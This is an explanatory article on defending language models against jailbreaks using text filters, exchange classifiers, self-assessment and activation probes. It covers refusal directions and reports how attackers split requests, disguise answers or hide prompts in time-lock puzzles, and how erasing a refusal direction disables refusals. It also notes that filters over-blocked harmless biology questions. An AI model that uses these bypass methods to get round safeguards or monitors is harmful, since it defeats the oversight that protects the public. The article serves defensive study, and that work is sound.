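# Defending AI models against jailbreaks by reading their internals

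## The proposal and the terms it uses

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. Companies that offer models to the public defend against jailbreaks mainly by training the model to decline harmful requests and by running separate filters on its input and output. A newer defence uses the numbers the model computes as it processes a request and produces an answer. It comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how models work inside.

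In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into getting around its filters, and that developers learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it by trying. If developers could look inside models instead, he wrote, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks" and to characterise what dangerous knowledge the models have.

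The argument rests on how developers make models. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can read the code to see what it will do. Training instead adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody designs the resulting mechanism. To find out whether a model will give a dangerous answer, developers therefore have to ask for it in as many ways as they can think of. If the model never gives one, they know only that it refused the requests they tried.

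Amodei's sentence contains two promises, blocking and revealing, and a developer could keep one without the other. Blocking happens while the model runs and requires a mechanism that decides within seconds whether an exchange may continue. Revealing means inspecting the model to find out what knowledge it contains, for example about nerve agents, including knowledge that no one has yet elicited. A detector can recognise that a request concerns nerve agents even if the developer has no idea whether the model's answer would be correct. Likewise, a full inventory of the model's dangerous knowledge would not stop anyone from extracting it.

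Blocking and revealing also belong to different parts of a developer's work. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five kinds: filtering training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before release. Blocking by reading internals would mostly be a form of monitoring. Revealing would be a form of evaluation, and its results could help developers decide what data to filter or whom to give access.

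### A guarantee or one more detector

The promise to block jailbreaks has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, access to the internals would guarantee that no prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet, could get a harmful answer past the defence. On the weak reading, the internals supply an additional detector that catches some of the attempts other safeguards miss, while keeping false alarms and computing at levels the developer can accept. A single working jailbreak refutes the strong reading but not the weak one, which concerns how many fewer attempts get through.

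There is a reasonable argument for the strong reading. Attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, but the model must at some point work out the content of a harmful answer in order to write it. If that work always left the same mark in the model's internal numbers, a check for the mark would cover every disguise. But researchers find such marks by comparing examples, and a prompt unlike any of those examples might produce the harmful answer without the mark. A guarantee would seem to need a nearly complete account of the model, and by Amodei's own figures, researchers were far from having one in 2025. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns of internal activity that they could match to concepts people understand) in a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

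Amodei also set more modest goals than "all jailbreaks" elsewhere in the essay. The long-run aim is a "brain scan", a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic's target for 2027 was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems, and Amodei bet strongly that a dependable diagnostic tool would exist within five to ten years. Such a tool would be very valuable, but it would not be guaranteed to find every problem.

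Anthropic follows the weak reading in its products. When it launched the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks, which work across most of a forbidden subject, is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's jailbreak defences, also starts from the premise that no defence is perfectly robust. This does not strictly contradict Amodei, who said "might" about a mature science of interpretability, not the safeguards of 2026. But the burden of proof remains with anyone who holds the strong reading.

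Either reading applies only where the developer runs the model on its own computers. Amodei conceded in a footnote that when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, users can strip the guardrails away. They can leave out a detector that reads the internals as easily as a text filter. The promise to reveal also applies to published models, since anyone who holds the weights can inspect them.

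### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Almost all current models are transformers, which process tokens through a series of layers. Interpretability work usually starts from the account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. Each layer then computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. Another part processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts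 the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

The list that all the layers add to is the residual stream. If x₀ is the starting list for a token and fₖ is what layer k contributes, then after L layers the stream holds

x_L = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L,

where each fₖ depends on the stream as layer k found it, for this token and for the earlier ones. GPT-3, the 2020 model from OpenAI, has 96 layers. The list has a few hundred numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

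Activations are the numbers a model computes in this way, in the stream and inside the layers. The model computes them anew for every token, while its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The running sum matters for defence because whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. A reading taken halfway through the layers therefore contains much of what the model has worked out so far, before it has written the next word. The reading is hard to interpret because many kinds of information have to share the same numbers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons, or small computing units, as the stream has numbers. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a weighted combination of all the numbers, along which harmfulness varies, rather than a single number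 that represents it.

### Refusal training, text filters and probes

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers do it after the main training, typically by rewarding the model for declining. The dangerous knowledge usually remains in the weights, and a jailbreak is a way to extract it despite the training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

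A text filter is a separate system that checks only the words going into or coming out of the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used two, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer as the model produces it. If either detects harmful material, the service can stop the exchange, regardless of what the model would have done.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In its simplest form it computes

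p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations for a token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p serves as an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. Since the model has already computed a in order to answer, the extra cost is negligible. The probe does have to learn w from labelled examples, though, and it will pick up whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, which need not be harmfulness.

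Developers already do what the weak reading of Amodei's first promise describes. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on activations to its defences against cyber misuse, and Cunningham and colleagues built a system that combines a probe with a conventional classifier. So the open questions about the weak reading are how much such detectors add and when they fail.

### How to measure a defence

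Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them are jailbreak attempts. A detector flags 90 of the 100, so its miss rate, the share of harmful inputs it fails to flag, is 10%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so its false positive rate is 1%. Of the ten attempts that pass the detector, the model declines six and answers four. The attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, is 4%. It is lower than the miss rate here because refusal training led the model to decline some of the attempts the detector missed.

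With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector in the example raised 1,089 flags, of which 90 were correct, so about eleven out of twelve flagged requests were harmless. This happens whenever harmful requests are rare, so developers of live services aim for false positive rates far below 1%.

The two kinds of error also trade off. A detector produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more attacks but stops more innocent users, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. The same trade-off applies to whole models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones in a single score, because a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals counted.

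The false positive rate of a live service is hard to measure directly because nobody has labelled the traffic. Developers often report instead the share of all traffic that their system flags or refuses, which was 0.05% for the system of Cunningham and colleagues. This share includes correct flags, but it is close to the false positive rate because almost all traffic is harmless. In the invented example, the share would be 1.09% and the false positive rate 1%.

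Attack success rates also need care, because a low rate per attempt does not by itself keep out an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security startup, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In December 2026 it listed 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons to Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of fifty would succeed would be about 95% for the first model and about 51% for the second. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations.

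A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. For example, a technique that gets answers to six of eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons is universal. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker can use one to get help throughout a whole project. Researchers use different thresholds for "universal". Cunningham and colleagues define it as "a majority" of questions, but their main result is that no attack in their testing programme obtained detailed answers to all eight of their questions, which is harder for an attacker to achieve. A report can therefore claim "no universal jailbreaks" even if some techniques work on five or six questions out of eight.

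### Why the question is pressing in 2026

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model could do without its safeguards, and that has changed. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that models in the class of Fable 5 could give malicious actors help that is unavailable from other sources, such as search engines. In one of its tests, these models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. The ability is useful in medicine, and Anthropic treats it as a warning about the design of dangerous viruses.

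OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks that exploit them, all without human direction. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was also the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that risk-assessment teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as credible.

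Developers have responded by selling the same model with different degrees of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two are one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A universal jailbreak of Fable in either field would therefore give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for organisations it has verified.

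Leading AI models differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four of them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. Within weeks of Fable 5's launch, however, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

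Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate research. At launch, Anthropic passed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, knowing that this would affect a good deal of legitimate research. Two months later, it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, though it still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A detector that separated harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately would let developers open more of these subjects to researchers without giving more help to attackers, which would be useful even if no detector ever stops every jailbreak.

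## What text filters catch and what they miss

A detector that reads activations is worth adding only if it catches jailbreaks that a good text filter misses, or catches the same ones with less compute. Text filters have become hard to outperform, but their failures show where reading the model's internals might help and where it would not.

### How Anthropic built its 2025 filters

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes Anthropic's filters in detail. The filters start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not obtain. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without rules for what is allowed, the filter stops too many harmless requests.

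A language model without refusal training wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, so the researchers did not have to collect real requests for weapons. They had these examples translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreaks so the filters would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also added a large pool of harmless requests. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

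The input classifier is a language model with further training on these examples. It reads the whole prompt and predicts whether it is harmful. The output classifier has a harder task, because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, then after k tokens it computes

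p_k = P(y = 1 | t₁, t₂, …, t_k),

where t₁ to t_k are the tokens so far. The service stops the answer as soon as p_k passes a threshold. In training, every partial answer carries the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to flag an answer that is heading towards dangerous detail before the detail arrives. This is important because the service cannot take back words that are already on the user's screen.

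Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means authorising people to try to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it works. It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, the best attempt answered six.

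The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, though outsiders found one universal jailbreak in a further contest. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38% of live traffic. Someone who sends twenty requests a day would see about one extra refusal every two weeks. The extra computing was the heavier burden because every request required it.

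### Split requests and disguised answers

Further testing showed that the filters shared a weakness, which was that one checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got past them by splitting harmful content into harmless-looking parts and by having the model disguise its answers. Some of the disguised answers looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt.

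Such attacks make the model less capable. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined splitting with disguise. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and a person who cannot check the answers would gain little from it. The other attack left about half of that advantage. Cunningham and colleagues find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce the model's ability even less.

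Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time with the whole conversation as context. A split request often becomes recognisable once the model begins to answer, because the answer brings the parts together. A disguised answer is also easier to recognise next to the prompt that asked for the disguise. The researchers did not have to train a special classifier, since their ordinary input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, which had used a smaller model to check the answers.

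The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and red-teamers needed 27 hours on average to find one of these. Only one attack against the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

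Two vulnerabilities are not many to base a comparison on. If both designs were equally strong and every query were an independent attempt, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. But red-teamers also found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against a later system that used less compute and had exchange classifiers throughout. That almost exactly matches the exchange classifier's earlier rate, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The next system kept the exchange classifier and put a probe in front of it.

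Hours of human effort may no longer be a good measure of how strong a filter is. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing an automated red-teaming system on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, with eight forbidden questions for each. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best attack people had submitted to the company's bug bounties. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before attackers do, but an attacker with comparable software would need far less time than the earlier red-teaming figures suggest.

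### Whether filtering has limits in principle

So far, each weakness has led to a repair, but mathematical arguments suggest that no filter can eliminate every weakness. Some of the assumptions behind these arguments fail for a monitor that reads the model's internals.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge outputs by their meaning, such as one that blocks all instructions for illegal acts. The paper assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule a user gives it, and that the user may know how to reverse the rule. A forbidden text then remains forbidden after rewriting, since the user can recover it. Some reversible rule can turn any forbidden text into any output the filter permits. A filter that has only the output cannot determine whether the model applied such a rule, so to be consistent it must forbid that output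 too. This applies to every output, so the filter must block everything or permit everything.

This result concerns guarantees, so a filter that recognises nearly all the disguises people actually use can still be very useful. In 2023, models often made mistakes when they followed complicated rules. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt, which may contain the rule. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters.

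If a prompt contains a program, a text filter may also have to work out what the program does. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as acting as a virus. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but antivirus companies have the same problem in practice and have never fully solved it.

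Glukhov and colleagues also consider users who split a harmful task into permitted parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot prevent this, however accurate it is, because no single conversation contains anything forbidden. But the user must know how the parts fit together, so how much an attacker gains depends on the task. In the extreme case, the parts are letters of the alphabet, and anyone who can arrange them into dangerous instructions already knows the instructions. The paper recommends treating this as a computer security problem, where access controls and user monitoring can reduce the risk, though nobody can eliminate it.

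Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter should be cheaper to run than the model it protects. If it were equally powerful, the developer could offer the filter to users instead, and would then have to make the filter itself safe. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. The maker of such a puzzle chooses two large prime numbers, publishes their product n and another number r, and asks for

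r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r and then keep squaring the result, t times in all. Additional computers do not help, since each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker, who knows the primes, can shorten the exponent first and get the answer almost immediately. Puzzles are therefore quick to make and take as long to solve as their maker chooses.

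An attacker could hide a harmful prompt inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues prove that a model and a set of such prompts can exist for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that ordinary prompts vary enough for harmful ones to hide among them. It also requires a model that solves the puzzles and follows the instructions inside. The researchers admit this is contrived, but note that attacks cryptographers once thought artificial have later worked in practice.

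They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing time than the model. That proof also uses an artificial measure of harm, in which an output counts as harmful if it contains a puzzle with harmful content behind it. So neither theorem shows that filters will fail on the models companies sell, though both rule out a general proof of safety for filters that work only from outside the model.

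A monitor that reads the model's own computation avoids some of these limits. Ball and colleagues restrict their conclusion to filters that work without access to the model's internals. In their proof, the prompt filter fails because it has too little time to solve the puzzle that hides the request. A probe doesn't need that time, because the model has already solved the puzzle and the request is somewhere in its activations. Similarly, the disguise that Glukhov and colleagues describe is less effective against a probe if the model works out the forbidden answer before rewriting it.

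This is probably the best theoretical reason to look inside the model, but it does not show that doing so would work. A probe must still recognise the hidden request in whatever form the model represents it, and neither paper proves that it could. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse methods based on internal representations, and they expected that consistent detection would be hard to guarantee with those methods too.

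Splitting a harmful task across several conversations works as well against a probe as against a text filter. The model can write each harmless part without representing the harmful whole, so the activations may contain no sign of it. If we count this as a jailbreak, it refutes the strong reading of Amodei's promise for any monitor that checks one conversation at a time. To detect the task, a developer would have to connect the conversations, and could do that with records from a text filter as well as with records from a probe.

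### The bypass of Fable 5

Developers repair their filters after somebody gets past them. One such repair, in June 2026, involved the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the government imposed export controls on it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software flaws for the researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

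Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards.

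The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a figure, so it is hard to judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, and doesn't show how well the classifier will work against the next one. Amodei's complaint about jailbreaks applies here, since Anthropic learned of the weakness only because somebody found it.

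Some false alarms are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band the safety margin, and for Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. In a later post on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
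|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

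The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. A technique that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks requests that Anthropic had blocked out of caution, but not the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

In biology, the margin was at first so wide that a journalist's question, "What is protein?", was sent to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic narrowed it in August, mainly by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also explains that this approach is limited because some beneficial research involves toxins or pathogens. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril,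 a drug for high blood pressure, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

The same problem exists in cybersecurity, where an authorised test and a real attack can involve identical requests but differ in who is asking and with whose permission. If the prompt does not contain that information, the model's activations will not contain it either, so reading internals would not remove this kind of error. Anthropic is instead trying to verify users.

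The June dispute was harder to settle because the government and the company had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

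- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of the technique

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain, the first item, is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

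Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon bypass would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the principle is reasonable, since a leak does little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Attack success rates alone are therefore a poor measure of how much danger a filter prevents.

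### Asking the model to judge its own conversation

Text-based methods can use everything a language model understands, which is a large advantage. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared specialised commercial filters with general-purpose models and found that simply asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better. Some of the filters caught almost none of the harmful questions when users asked them directly or with an unfamiliar jailbreak. However, the general models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. Refusal training therefore still lets models assist with a good deal of harm that they can recognise.

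Anthropic now uses this ability on live traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Most of the computing needed to judge a long conversation goes into processing it, which Claude has already done to answer. Reusing the stored results keeps the extra computing below 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

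On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they exclude misuse that both systems miss. The method improves as models do. In a test of four models at the same false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网. The method also works on unfamiliar kinds of misuse. After the researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

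Self-assessment is much weaker at stopping attacks as they happen. When the researchers used it to block answers, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker immediately learns which wording to change and can keep trying. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and groups the flags by account every night, so its staff can investigate accounts with many serious flags. Zhang and colleagues write that since June this has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In September it led the company to a group using Claude to automate an investment scam, according to 凤凰网.

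Grouping flags by account also helps detect tasks split across several requests, as long as some of the requests look suspicious. An investigation the next day can interrupt a project that needs weeks of help, but it comes too late if a single answer is enough.

Self-assessment draws on results that Claude computed and stored during the conversation, so it is not purely a text filter. Ball and colleagues' argument about low-compute prompt filters doesn't apply to it either, because it is not weaker than the model it monitors. However, it depends on the model to report honestly, while a probe reads the activations directly. Developers who propose a probe for offline monitoring now have to compare it with self-assessment, and the difference in compute, which counted heavily against the filters of 2025, has become small.

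### What filters leave in the model

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic handled those chats while its filters against biological weapons were not blocking anything. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. When Anthropic later checked the transcripts with another model, it found 1,197 that looked high-risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap seems to have done no harm, but without logs of flagged traffic, Anthropic could have discovered any harm only by going back to the raw transcripts.

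Even a small fault in the surrounding software can let harmful text past a working filter. During red-teaming of Anthropic's first prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the service still delivered up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

Such faults matter because the model behind the filter remains just as capable. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would only have to remove the refusal training to get all of Mythos's hacking abilities. To remove dangerous knowledge from the model, a developer would need to know what to look for and then change the training data or the weights. Filter logs are of limited use in finding that knowledge because they contain only what users have asked about.

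## How harmful requests and refusals show up in activations

A monitor that reads activations can catch a disguised harmful request only if the request leaves a recognisable trace in them. Researchers have looked for such traces mainly in open models, whose weights anyone can download. They usually assume that a concept such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction, so that activations move further in that direction as requests become more harmful. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has also worked for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment.

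### Estimating a direction

We can treat the activations for one token at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The simplest estimate of a harmfulness direction is the line from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. If h₁ to h_m are harmful prompts, g₁ to g_n are harmless ones, and a(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, then

d = (1/m) Σ a(hᵢ) − (1/n) Σ a(gⱼ), and v = d / |d|,

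where |d| is the length of d. To score a new prompt, researchers project its activations onto v:

s(x) = v · a(x).

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, −0.6). The average harmful prompt scores 3.4 and the average harmless one −1.6. A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.0, so a detector with its threshold halfway between the averages, at 0.9, would flag it.

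This method needs few examples and no training, unlike the probes that developers use in live services. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Researchers have to choose a layer and a token, and they often take the last token of the prompt because attention can bring information there from the whole text. Many also report the cosine between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

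Like a probe, v picks up any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or how often they mention weapons. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of one family of open models, warns that a direction can therefore score well on prompts like those used to build it without capturing harmfulness.

### The refusal direction

In the best-known study of this kind, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found a single direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. It was surprising that so much of the effect of refusal training depended on one direction, because that training can change billions of weights.

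Later work found more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on the model's answers instead of averaging prompts. They found whole "cones" of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. The models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and all of them had cones of up to five dimensions. Their search also gave directions with fewer side effects. Erasing a direction made from averages worsened a model's score on a test of truthfulness, and erasing one found by the search did about 40% less damage. The averages had apparently picked up something besides refusal.

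Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two such directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute from the output of earlier ones. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, though each additional one had less influence on refusals. The researchers cannot rule out that more such directions exist.

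*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes another direction, representing a compliant persona, that also suppresses refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. If the persona simply cancelled refusal, the similarity would be close to −1.

A monitor that tracked only one refusal direction would therefore miss some of what determines whether a model refuses. A more basic problem is that a successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing, so the refusal signal is likely to be weak in the cases the monitor is supposed to catch.

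### Harmfulness without refusal

The most important finding for defence is that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template. Chat software wraps each request in this fixed template, so a few template tokens come between the user's last word and the start of the answer.

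The test requests contained no jailbreaks, and they included some the model had handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even for these mistakes. At the last token of the chat template that follows the request, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

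Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request's activations makes the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions have different meanings. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore made the model refuse without changing its assessment of the request, which the harmfulness direction did change.

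Commenting on a forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words it has learned to use when refusing. It is therefore unclear whether these models have any deeper representation of declining. The evidence about harmfulness is not weakened, because it comes from the change to "Certainly".

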